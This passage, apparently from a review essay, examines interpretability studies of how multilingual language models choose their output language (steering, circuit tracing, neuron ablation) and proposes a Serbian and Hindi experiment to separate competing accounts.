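averaged over the first three tokens of the reply. It is −1 if the model is certain to write English and +1 if it is certain to write Hindi.

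They trained an autoencoder for each layer and looked for features that were more active on Hindi than on matching English text and that raised Δ*M* when turned up slightly. They then compared how the selected features responded to each English sentence and its Hindi translation, and found a few directions that accounted for most of the differences. "Low-rank" refers to these few directions. Finally, in adjacent low-to-middle layers of the network, they pushed the features along those directions and reduced the part of the features' activity that resembled the model's usual English state.

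These are the values of Δ*M* for the full method and its controls:

| Intervention | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Instruction to answer in the language | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Same number of random features | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| Layers outside the chosen range | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Selected features without the low-rank directions | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Low-rank directions across all features | −0.07 | −0.06 |
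| Full method | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The full method clearly worked better than any alternative. The Hindi edit raised the Spanish score by only 0.03, so it doesn't seem to be a general push away from English. Performance on other tasks fell by 0.01, although the abstract reports an improvement.

The random features are a weaker control than they look. Saha and colleagues chose the successful features partly because they raised Δ*M*, the same measure they used to judge the result. Most random features would have nothing to do with language. A stricter control would use features that are just as active on Hindi but didn't raise Δ*M* during selection.

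Finding a few dominant directions also doesn't show that a small circuit produces them. If activations for Hindi text differ from those for English by a consistent average shift plus some noise, the strongest direction will be close to that shift, whether one component or thousands produced it.

Their proposed test of necessity has a similar problem. They set the selected features to zero during the edit and expect the gain in Hindi to disappear. That would show that the edit works through the features it changes, but not that the unedited model needs those features to answer a Hindi question in Hindi.

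The Hindi measure also depends on script. A token counts as Hindi only if at least about 60% of its letters are Devanagari, so Marathi text would count and romanised Hindi, which Saha and colleagues deliberately leave out of the study, would not. They correctly argue that the Spanish results rule out a script switch as the explanation. But they identify Spanish tokens using a list of Spanish words, so a push towards common Spanish words would also raise the score.

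Saha and colleagues succeeded, whereas Qian and Scherrer failed to reproduce the switch to English with selected features. The results could differ because Saha and colleagues used a different model, steered away from English rather than towards it, changed several layers, and measured the probabilities of the first few tokens instead of the language of a full translation.

### Repairing language control in the last layers

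Tamo and colleagues changed the model itself rather than its activations. Their averages for Qwen-3-32B on the MMLU general-knowledge test, 45% of answers in the right language with single-language prompts and 8% with English instructions, hide large differences between languages. The 45% also includes English prompts, which Qwen always answered in English. Without them, the average is 34%. These are the shares for each language:

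| Language of the question | Whole prompt in that language | Instruction in English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| French | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Arabic | 48.4% | 1.3% |
| Japanese | 52.3% | 25.0% |
| Hindi | 69.1% | 14.1% |

Mixing languages in the prompt therefore made Qwen less likely to keep to the intended language only for Arabic, Japanese and Hindi. It almost never kept to Spanish or French, even without mixing.

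In Qwen-3-32B, the logit lens showed that the probability of words in the target language rose only after layer 55, close to the output. Tamo and colleagues so retrained the last two layers on business questions, with the reasoning written in the question's language, and tested the model on other subjects. On mixed prompts, it kept to the right language 99.6% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 74.4%. Retraining the whole model gave 99.9% language consistency and 78.8% accuracy. BLOOM's consistency rose from 29.5% to 98.7% after they retrained only its last layer.

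They also tried retraining randomly selected layers. On the same mixed prompts, Qwen then kept to the right language 98.3% of the time, almost as often as after the successful repair, but only 1.7% of its answers were correct. On other tests, it kept to the right language 38% to 98% of the time, and nearly every answer was wrong. When the whole prompt was in English, only 1 to 2% of its answers were in English.

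This control experiment shows that retraining the last layers was a good way to fix the language without ruining the model. Retraining other layers also changed the language dramatically, so the experiment doesn't show that those layers have no influence on it. The language score also provides little evidence about language control when a model can no longer answer questions.

Unstable training may partly explain the collapse. When Tamo and colleagues retrained the last four layers of Qwen for three passes through the data, consistency was 100% and accuracy was 67%. After five passes, consistency fell to 45% and accuracy to 2%. One failed attempt with random layers is therefore weak evidence about those layers. A better comparison would retrain several blocks of the same size, such as two adjacent middle layers, and adjust the training separately for each.

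#### Why a repair doesn't locate the fault

Even a perfect comparison would not show which layers normally control the output language. The last layers affect every word the model writes, so training them can correct an error that began much earlier. Suppose a middle layer normally passes on the information that the question is in Hindi, but an English instruction disrupts this. The last layers could learn to get that information directly from the question's tokens, which still contain it. The model would then answer in Hindi even though the fault in the middle layer remained.

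The patching experiments make this possibility plausible. In several smaller models, information about the output language was already affecting the answer well before the last layers. The last layers may mostly turn that information into words.

Tamo and colleagues also report that activations in the middle layers stayed virtually the same after retraining, and present this as evidence that they had isolated language control. But the middle layers were frozen and come before the retrained ones, so their activations for a given prompt could not change. The result confirms that only the last layers were retrained, but it would be the same whichever layers normally control language.

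### A handle and a mechanism

These experiments found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. They distinguish this from a mechanism, the set of parts that determines the output when nobody intervenes. In Srivastav's two small models the handle was compact, since steering along a single direction at a single layer was enough to change the language of most of the output. This means the models already have most of what they need to write in the other language, and switching to it doesn't require rebuilding the whole state.

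But the same steering direction could exist in two different models. In one, a single attention head detects Hindi in any script and adds 5 units along the Hindi axis. In the other, 1,000 neurons each add 0.005 units, and most of them stay active when the script or word order changes. The first model fits the localised-abstraction account and the second fits the surface-invariance account. Both models add 5 units in total, so subtracting 5 units along the axis has the same immediate effect in each.

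Projecting out the direction doesn't distinguish the two models either, because it removes the contributions of all the parts at once. Even if a model then stopped writing Hindi, the researcher would not know how many parts had contributed. Removing the parts one at a time would distinguish the models, because the first would lose all 5 units when the head was removed, whereas the second would lose only 0.1% of the total with each neuron.

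A successful push also does not show what the direction represents. A vector made from Devanagari Hindi and English text contains every consistent difference between them, including letters, common words and perhaps an abstract signal for Hindi. Any of these could make the model write Hindi. A more informative test would be to build the vector from romanised Hindi and check whether it still makes the model write Devanagari, but none of these studies did this.

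## Tracing the circuit from prompt to output word

Steering can make a model write Hindi without showing which parts of the model normally produce Hindi. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for those parts on a particular prompt and work out how they affect one another, from the words of the prompt to the next word of the answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied it to a model completing the same sentence in three languages.

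### How a circuit is traced

The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, starts by replacing the model's feed-forward layers with something easier to interpret. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate those layers. It has a dictionary of features like a sparse autoencoder's, but it predicts what a feed-forward layer will put out from what goes in. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Leaving out a constant,

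output of layer *m* ≈ sum, over all features in layers up to *m*, of (activation × the vector the feature writes to layer *m*)

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. For each prompt, they kept the attention patterns (which earlier tokens each head draws on) fixed at their original values. The direct effects of features on one another then add up:

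contribution of feature A to feature B = activation of A × the amount one unit of A adds to B's input

If a feature for French text has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the input of a feature for the word "grand", the French feature contributes 1.2 to that input. Calculating these contributions for all active features gives an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the predicted word. The researchers then remove the weakest parts of the graph and group features with related meanings by hand.

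The transcoder never imitates the model perfectly, so the graph also has error nodes, which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that adding this error back preserves the original layers' outputs. The corrected version therefore gives the original answer on that prompt even if the features are poor, so a matching answer is not evidence that the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis. To test it, they choose and label groups of features before measuring any effects, then change those groups in the original model.

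### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The three prompts were 'The opposite of "small" is', followed by an opening quotation mark, and its French and Chinese translations. Their graphs were similar. Features on the word "small" represented size, and features at the end of the prompt represented the task of finding an antonym. Together they led to features for saying "large". Of the 27 features in these shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. After pruning, 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs, so the influence of the shared features varied between prompts.

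A separate group of features represented the language. In the first few layers, at the last token, some features responded to an opening quotation mark in French text and others to the beginning of a French document. English and Chinese had equivalent features. These features helped activate the right word in the right language.

Lindsey and colleagues then swapped each part separately:

| Features swapped | Position | Answer after the swap |
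|---|---|---|
| Antonym for synonym | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" for "hot" | Early layers, on the word "small" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| One language for another | First few layers, last token | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that, for this sentence, the model represents the task and the word independently of the language. The third swap shows that the language can also change without affecting the task or the word.

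The swaps changed the answer only once the synonym features were about four times as active as on a normal synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times the normal level. As with steering, this makes the result weaker evidence of how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their translations, which depended more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. The English quotation-mark features worked mostly by suppressing other features that would have suppressed the English word. An English default would help explain why models in several ablation experiments fell back on English, since shared features would still favour an English word without a language signal.

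To see how generally languages share features, researchers compared the features active on English paragraphs about many topics with those active on their French and Chinese translations. Features in the middle layers overlapped more across languages than those in the first and last layers. The overlap was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French.

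The antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" partly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, but the attribution graph omits this effect because it holds attention fixed. This is a serious gap for language control, since other studies found that a few heads carry the choice of language or script. The graph includes heads only as part of the connections between features, so even a head that controlled the output language would not appear as a component. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. The example therefore shows that a model can divide the work in this way, but not how often this happens.

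### Models trained on different mixes of languages

Training on mostly English text could explain both the English default and the shared features. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the rest was split equally among the other four languages. The researchers trained another model without any English. They compared these models, which had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, with Llama-3.2-1B.

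Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by the entropy of its activity across languages, much as LAPE does for neurons, but counted short sequences of text instead of tokens. The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This happened with every training mix, and in the model without English the peak was at layers 5 and 6. A model can therefore develop shared middle layers without training mostly on English. A set of 4-layer models did not show the pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that it requires a minimum model size, though the 4-layer models also trained on much simpler text.

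A high score shows only that a feature is active in many languages, so a feature for commas would also score highly. The attribution graphs strengthen the case for shared meaning because they contain groups of multilingual middle-layer features that contribute to the same answer in different languages.

Language identity was clearest in the last layers. In each language, a small number of features were active on 50 to 100% of tokens. Most of the tokens where they were inactive came at the beginning of a text, where it can be hard to tell English, French and German apart. This suggests that the features for these languages respond to more than the Latin alphabet, since the alphabet is obvious from the first word. They could still be responding to typical French or German words.

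Harrasse and colleagues also found early features that indicated the output language after a quotation mark, as in Claude, but they did not find such features consistently on other prompts. A feature for "an opening quotation mark in French" is more specific than one for "French". A model might determine the output language by combining many such specific clues, with different ones available on each prompt.

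In the graphs, the late language features got their input directly from early features and from the tokens themselves. The researchers set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next words, but making it the top choice usually required changing other features too, or trying several intervention strengths. The late features clearly influence the output language but don't seem to determine it alone, so the researchers' conclusion that such interventions "can reliably shift the model's output language" is stronger than this result supports.

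The direct route from early to late layers could also be partly an artefact of the transcoder. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoder could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which gave the right outputs through the wrong route. The usual penalty for using too many features encouraged this. If a model detects French in layer 2, passes the signal through layer 6 and uses it in layer 11, a cross-layer feature can write straight from layer 2 to layer 11, so the graph could leave out layer 6. This problem would produce direct connections between distant layers like the one seen here, though the post gives only preliminary evidence that it happens in real language models.

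Reconstruction error adds more uncertainty. Harrasse and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.75 to 0.8, meaning that an estimated 75 to 80 percent of the prompt's influence on the output passes through features. The rest passes through error nodes that nobody can interpret. They also trained the transcoders on sequences of only 16 tokens, long enough for a short sentence but not for a conversation that changes language.

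### Grammar shared across languages

Language models can use the same internal features for a grammatical property in different languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to identify features at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a linear probe in each of up to 23 languages and found the 32 features that most affected the probe's output. The sets for different languages had a Jaccard similarity of up to 0.5, which for two languages means that about 21 of the 32 features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

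Removing the features shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a few very general features held most of the information. However, Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

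They therefore also changed single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature often changed the intended grammatical property, such as turning the present tense into the past, and rarely changed others. For some properties one feature wasn't enough, and setting features to extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

The autoencoders may exaggerate the sharing because they were trained on mostly English text. An autoencoder trained this way is unlikely to use part of its dictionary for a plural found only in Turkish. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that theirs also reconstructed other languages well, which reduces this concern. Harrasse and colleagues avoided the problem by training their transcoders on equal amounts of each language, and still found shared features in the middle layers.

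### The same task traced through neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the model's own neurons. This avoids reconstruction error because no second network is used to approximate the model. The usual objection is that a circuit made of neurons would need far more units than one made of sparse features.

They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must choose, for example, "are" after "The parents near the car". They kept a chosen set of neurons intact, set the others to their average values, and measured the model's preference for the right verb:

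faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit intact − preference with every neuron averaged) / (preference of the full model − preference with every neuron averaged)

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, and removing those neurons eliminated almost all of the preference. With an improved method for ranking units by their contribution, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. Some neurons also showed a division like the one in the transcoder studies. A neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages, while one in layer 30 distinguished the English pronoun "it" from Russian nouns and pronouns.

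Arora and colleagues then repeated the antonym experiment in the instruction-tuned version of the model, with six words in nine languages, or 54 prompts. They looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer separated one language from the other eight. Hundreds of neurons strongly separated languages in this way, compared with tens for a particular word, such as "hot", or for a property, such as temperature. The language neurons were spread throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers. The neurons for words were in the early and middle layers, and those for properties were only in the middle layers. The researchers found no neuron that controls the output language by itself.

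The number of language neurons probably overstates how many are involved in choosing a language. One English neuron in the first layer responds to the word "Answer", and a German one responds to "Ant", the beginning of "Antwort" (answer). These neurons probably separated the languages perfectly because each prompt contained the word for "answer" in its own language. Each language also had only six prompts, while each word had nine, so a neuron could more easily pass the threshold for a language by chance.

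For some languages, the contributions were also quite concentrated. A single neuron in the last layer accounted for 24% of the total on Hindi prompts and for nothing on prompts in other languages. It could be responding to the Devanagari script, since Hindi was the only language in the experiment written in it. The largest contribution from one neuron was 9% for Arabic and under 5% for English.

These figures estimate how much each neuron contributed. Arora and colleagues don't report switching the language neurons off or measuring the faithfulness of a language circuit, as they did for verbs. Their finding is good evidence against a single controlling neuron of the kind their search could detect, but it doesn't show how many neurons the model needs to stay in Hindi.

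They also found no neuron for antonyms in general, although Claude had features for this. Besides the difference in models, this comparison is between neurons and transcoder features. One transcoder feature can represent the combined work of many neurons, so the same mechanism could look compact in a circuit of features and spread out in a circuit of neurons.

### Shared meaning and language-specific output

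These studies use different methods but support a similar division of labour between layers. The early layers contain units that detect the language of the prompt. Much of the meaning and grammar in the middle layers is common to several languages, while many units near the output are specific to one. The patching experiments on translation, including *Separating Syntax from Language*, are compatible with this division because they could change the output language while the content stayed the same.

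The localised-abstraction account is right that the language signal is separable from the meaning, since Lindsey and colleagues changed the language and kept the meaning. But they did it with a group of fairly specific features, and the neuron study found language-specific contributions throughout the network. Neither result suggests that a single module stores the output language.

The shared units don't support the surface-invariance account either, because a unit that is equally active in English and French can't determine which of the two the model writes in. Some of the language-specific units might stay active when Hindi is written in a different script, as the account requires, but none of these studies traced the same language in two scripts.

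All of the circuits also end at one word, so they show how a model might select the language of its answer but not how it stays in that language for a whole reply. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the top of its output distribution, where the most likely words are. A compact circuit for the top word may therefore leave out much of what determines the probabilities of less likely words, including the foreign ones that sometimes appear partway through a reply.

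The number of components may also depend on where in the circuit researchers look. In Claude, swapping early features was enough to change the language, but in Harrasse and colleagues' much smaller models, swapping late features usually wasn't. The neuron-forcing experiments left open the possibility that a small early controller switches on many late neurons. These two results would be consistent with that, but they come from different models.

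## Experiments that would separate the two accounts

Verma and colleagues ran separate experiments on neurons that survive romanisation and neurons that survive shuffling, using groups of different sizes and different ways of disabling them. A more decisive experiment would run the same tests on three sets of units: those that follow a language across scripts, those that follow a script across languages, and those that merely survive shuffling. Most of the methods already exist, though researchers developed several for other questions.

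### Choosing and matching the three sets

Serbian is the best language for finding units that follow a language, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A unit belongs in the language set if it is active on Serbian in both scripts and much less active on other languages. If *a* is the unit's average activation on each kind of text, one possible score is

language score = the lower of *a*(Serbian, Cyrillic) and *a*(Serbian, Latin) − the higher of *a*(Russian, Cyrillic) and *a*(Slovene, Latin)

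Subtracting the Russian and Slovene values excludes units that respond only to Cyrillic or Latin letters. Both languages are Slavic, so a unit that responds to Slavic vocabulary in general would score low too. Croatian would be a bad comparison because it is so close to Serbian that a unit for Serbian should respond to both.

Hindi and Marathi are a good pair for finding units that follow a script, because they are different languages that both use Devanagari:

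script score = the lower of *a*(Hindi, Devanagari) and *a*(Marathi, Devanagari) − the higher of *a*(Hindi, Latin) and *a*(Marathi, Latin)

The shuffling set would contain units that pass a test such as LAPE on both normal and shuffled text but don't qualify for either of the other sets. Many of these units probably respond to particular words or spellings.

The researcher needs all three sets of units for each language tested, because disabling Devanagari units in a model that is writing Serbian would reveal nothing. For Serbian, the script set would come from Serbian and Russian text in Cyrillic. For Hindi, the language set would come from Hindi text in Devanagari and naturally romanised Hindi. The researcher should select units using translations of the same sentences, so that topics don't differ, and test them on new sentences. Repeating the selection for SAE features and attention heads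 would also be worthwhile.

The sets then need to match in number, layer, activity and effect on general fluency. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched 5,000 random sets of three attention heads in GPT-2 small and kept the 16 whose depth, harm to the task and overall change in the output were closest to those of the heads they were studying. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, instead disturbed the network by the same amount and in the same place as the ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the removed part had computed. A language experiment should include both controls, since a set could seem important just because it is generally useful or because removing it causes a large disturbance.

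Ordinary perplexity on Serbian is a bad way to match fluency, since it also rises when the model shifts probability to another language. For Cyrillic text, the researcher could calculate perplexity over only the Cyrillic candidates for the next token. Suppose that after an ablation the model gives 2% to the correct Serbian word, 3% to all other Cyrillic tokens and 95% to English. The correct word then has 40% of the Cyrillic probability, so the model still predicts the next Serbian word well, and the ablation has mainly damaged its control of which language it writes in. For Serbian in Latin letters, the researcher would have to identify Serbian candidates with a word list instead of by their characters.

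### Testing necessity, sufficiency and rescue

To test whether a set is necessary, the researcher would ask questions in Serbian and disable the set gradually. If a unit's usual value is *a* on Serbian and *b* on other languages, each step sets it to

new value = *a* + *k*(*b* − *a*)

where *k* = 0 changes nothing and *k* = 1 removes the whole difference. The value *b* should be an average over many languages, because inserting English values might push the model towards English. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that the usual ablations fall at uncontrolled points on a scale like this one. For a neuron with a value of 6 on Serbian and 2 on other languages, setting it to zero means *k* = 1.5, which goes well past the normal value for the other languages.

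To test whether a set of units is sufficient, the researcher would ask the model questions in English and set those units to the values they usually have when it writes Serbian. With the language set, the model should answer in Serbian, in either script. With the Cyrillic set, it should answer in Cyrillic, but the language might be Russian.

In a rescue test, the researcher first disables a much wider group of units, including all three sets, until the model stops writing Serbian. They then restore one set to its usual values. If restoring the language set brings back Serbian and restoring its matched control doesn't, the language set can make the model write in Serbian without most of the other units that normally support that choice.

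Serbian also allows a stricter rescue test. The prompt is in Cyrillic, but the restored values come from Serbian in Latin letters. If the set represents Serbian regardless of script, these values should work about as well as values from Cyrillic text, and the reply should still be in Cyrillic.

Every test should cover whole replies, since a model can start in the right language and then drift into another. It should also include prompts that name the language and prompts that don't, because in Kojima and colleagues' experiments, naming a language often overrode the effect of forcing neuron activations.

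### Scoring the replies

The researcher should score each reply separately for language, script, content and fluency. Simple rules can convert every Serbian reply to the same script before classification, so the classifier can't use the script to identify the language. Counting characters is enough to identify the script. Content is preserved if the reply means the same as the model's reply without intervention. The researcher should judge fluency in whatever language the reply uses, so that good English counts as fluent even when the model should have written Serbian.

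A simple measure of how specifically a set affects the choice of language is

specificity = wrong-language rate with the set disabled − wrong-language rate with its matched control disabled

Replies too broken to identify would count as failures of fluency, not as wrong-language replies. The share of replies that keep their content belongs next to this number. Here is an example with invented numbers for Serbian:

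| Set disabled (invented data) | Wrong language | Wrong language, matched control | Specificity | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language set | 64% | 9% | 55 points | 88% |
| Script set | 12% | 10% | 2 points | 90% |
| Shuffling set | 58% | 41% | 17 points | 35% |

In this example, the language set has a large and specific effect. The script set hardly affects the language, though it might still make the model write Serbian in Latin letters, which the script score would show. Comparison with its control shows that the shuffling set matters less than the language set, although its raw effect is almost as large. The shuffling set also does much more general damage than the other two, and most replies lose their content. This could happen if the researcher matched the sets poorly.

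With 200 replies per condition, the standard error of the 55-point difference would be about 4 points. That doesn't include variation between control sets, so the researcher would need to draw many random control sets, especially in a model like Gemma-2-2B, where Verma and colleagues' controls gave erratic results.

### What each result would favour

The first four results in this table correspond to the four possible cases, in which the components are few or many and abstract or surface-bound. The other results suggest that the question should be reframed.

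| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| A few units from the language set control the language in both scripts, and the script set changes only the script | Few components, abstract |
| A few units from the script set are needed for Serbian in Cyrillic but not in Latin letters, and the language set does little | Few components, tied to surface form |
| Disabling the language set changes the language gradually in both scripts, and no small group is enough | Many units, invariant |
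| The effect builds up gradually in one script only, mainly with the script or shuffling set | Many units, tied to surface form |
| The language changes only when the researcher disables the language and script sets together | Neither account alone, because either kind of unit can maintain the language |
| Neurons give one result and attention heads another | An answer for each kind of component, not one for the whole model |
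| Serbian gives one result and Hindi another | An answer for each language |
| Several sets with no units in common work equally well | No unique set of components in charge |
| No set has more effect than its controls | No conclusion, because the selection may have missed the important units |

The third result would best support the surface-invariance account. If the shuffling set had a large specific effect and the language set did not, that would instead favour the view that control is tied to surface form.

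The fifth result would make the debate especially hard to settle, because a researcher who disabled only one of the two sets would see little effect and wrongly conclude that this set plays no part in language control.

### Counting the units a switch needs

The two accounts treat localisation as a yes-or-no matter, but the number of units needed for a switch would measure it by degree. The researcher would rank the units on separate text and add them one at a time, recording two numbers:

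- the removal number, which is how many units they must disable to reach a specificity of 50 points
- the activation number, which is how many they must activate to get Serbian replies to half of the English prompts

Both the activation number and the removal number are needed because compact systems can have different structures. If any one of five heads is enough to make the model write in Serbian, the activation number is 1 and the removal number is 5. If the model needs all five heads, the activation number is 5 and the removal number is 1. If a thousand neurons each contribute a little, both numbers will be in the hundreds.

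These numbers are upper limits, since a better ranking might find a smaller group that works. They can be compared only within one kind of unit, so ten SAE features and ten neurons represent different degrees of localisation.

### Compensation after ablation

If the model keeps writing Serbian without the language set, the set may be unimportant, or other components may have made up for its loss. Gong and colleagues studied this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small. When the model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help it write "Mary". Removing all three changed the model's preference for the correct name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

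They found backups by removing each remaining head with and without the three main heads in place, and measuring how much its effect grew without them. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. When they removed the matched sets of heads instead of the three main ones, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. They then removed the main heads again and froze the backups this method had identified, holding them at their original outputs so that they couldn't compensate, and the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. The same procedure would show how much Serbian depends on the language set when nothing can take over for it.

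Ahmad and colleagues disagree about what happens in such cases. They argue that the compensating parts aren't dormant backups. Instead, these parts always push against the main signal, and this opposition shrinks when the signal does. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true, and gradually changed the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect. Of 81 other units, 68 responded along a straight line, and 52 of those pushed against the main neurons. On the *k* scale, their rule is

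contribution = *own* + *γ*(1 − 2*k*)

where *own* is what the unit contributes at the midpoint between the two values and *γ* measures its fixed response to the signal. With *own* = 2 and *γ* = −2, the unit contributes 0 in the undisturbed model, 2 at *k* = 0.5 and 4 at *k* = 1. It would look dormant even though it was responding to the signal all along.

A gradual ablation can distinguish such a unit from a true backup, though a full ablation can't. The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay near zero and then rise suddenly. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to three steps and predicted the steps in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This is good evidence against sudden switching in those units, though they note that another smooth curve might fit equally well. They also found straight-line responses in seven of the ten heads they could test in the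 GPT-2 circuit that Gong and colleagues studied.

This disagreement affects how many units count as part of language control. A unit that always makes Serbian less likely should count, because it helps determine the language during normal writing, but a backup that is inactive until something breaks should not.

### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also work by putting the model into a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even if every unit has a normal value. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from a state at (1, 0) and the second from a state at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They found such shifts in practice with three common methods,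 including patching with average differences and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction.

Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models to test whether researchers can tell the difference. The pathways were inactive on all the normal prompts in the tests, but some interventions activated them and produced the expected answer through them.

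On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common measures of how far the changed state was from normal states were worse than guessing at identifying false successes, which relied on a planted pathway. A better test kept later neurons within the range they have when the model gives the same answer without intervention, then checked whether the model still gave that answer. This test ranked a false success above a genuine one 82 to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When only the combination of values was abnormal, the rate fell to 39 to 70% on the three larger models.

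Liu and Chen found few signs of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions did so on one grammar task, but only when they prevented the method from using the direction that normally carries the answer. To check the Serbian experiment, researchers could activate the language set, keep later neurons within their range for ordinary Serbian replies, and see whether the model still writes Serbian. Passing this check would rule out only the hidden pathways that are easier to detect.

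### Dormant pathways and learned directions

Instead of selecting units, a researcher might train a direction to switch the language when copied between prompts. This makes a further illusion possible, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate with a network that has three hidden values. For an input *x*, these are

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. The output ignores *h*₁, and *h*₂ could affect it but is always zero.

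An input of 1 gives *h* = (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If a researcher copies only the component along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the second state into the first, the result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though *h*₃ has not changed. The copy uses the difference in *h*₁, which normally has no effect on the output, to activate *h*₂, which is normally inactive.

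Researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Copying one trained direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying the whole layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. If the direction had carried the signal the model normally uses, removing that part should have made little difference.

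*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recommends comparing the effect of any learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find such parts. On an existing benchmark, a popular training method scored a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Training the direction to match a target effect instead of maximising the effect removed most of the excess.

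If changing the state along one direction makes the model write Serbian, but copying the whole state does not, that direction is poor evidence that the model normally uses that place to choose Serbian. This comparison can still miss an illusion, because in the three-value network the false direction and the whole state have exactly the same effect. The researcher would also need to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output, as Makelov and colleagues did.

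### Several mechanisms that fit the same data

Even an intervention that passes these checks may not identify a unique mechanism. Makelov and colleagues note that the three-value network can also be described with a different set of axes, in which the "false" direction replaces *h*₃ as the axis that carries the signal, one of the other two is disconnected, and the other is dormant. The network computes exactly the same thing under both descriptions. In a real model, individual neurons and heads give some reason to prefer one description, but learned directions do not.

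More flexible methods make false findings more likely. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that matching a network to a proposed algorithm becomes meaningless if the method can use any mapping between them. With a flexible enough method, a researcher could find a variable for "Serbian" in a network that has none.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup component and an irrelevant one can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the undisturbed model. A researcher could not distinguish the two with such measurements, no matter how much text they used.

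Researchers can exclude the units in the successful language set and search again. If they find a second set that works equally well in all three tests, the first set is not the only possible controller. The second set could be a backup, so they should also check whether it contributes while the first is working.

### Feature nonlocality as a measure of abstractness

All three sets depend on which languages and scripts the researcher compares. A separate measure of abstractness would help show whether the language set differs from the others in anything besides how it was chosen. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) defines one candidate, feature nonlocality, by how widely a feature draws on the preceding text.

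For a feature with activation *z*, the influence of token *t* is the squared length of the gradient of *z* with respect to that token's input vector *x*(*t*):

*J*(*t*) = ‖∂*z*/∂*x*(*t*)‖²

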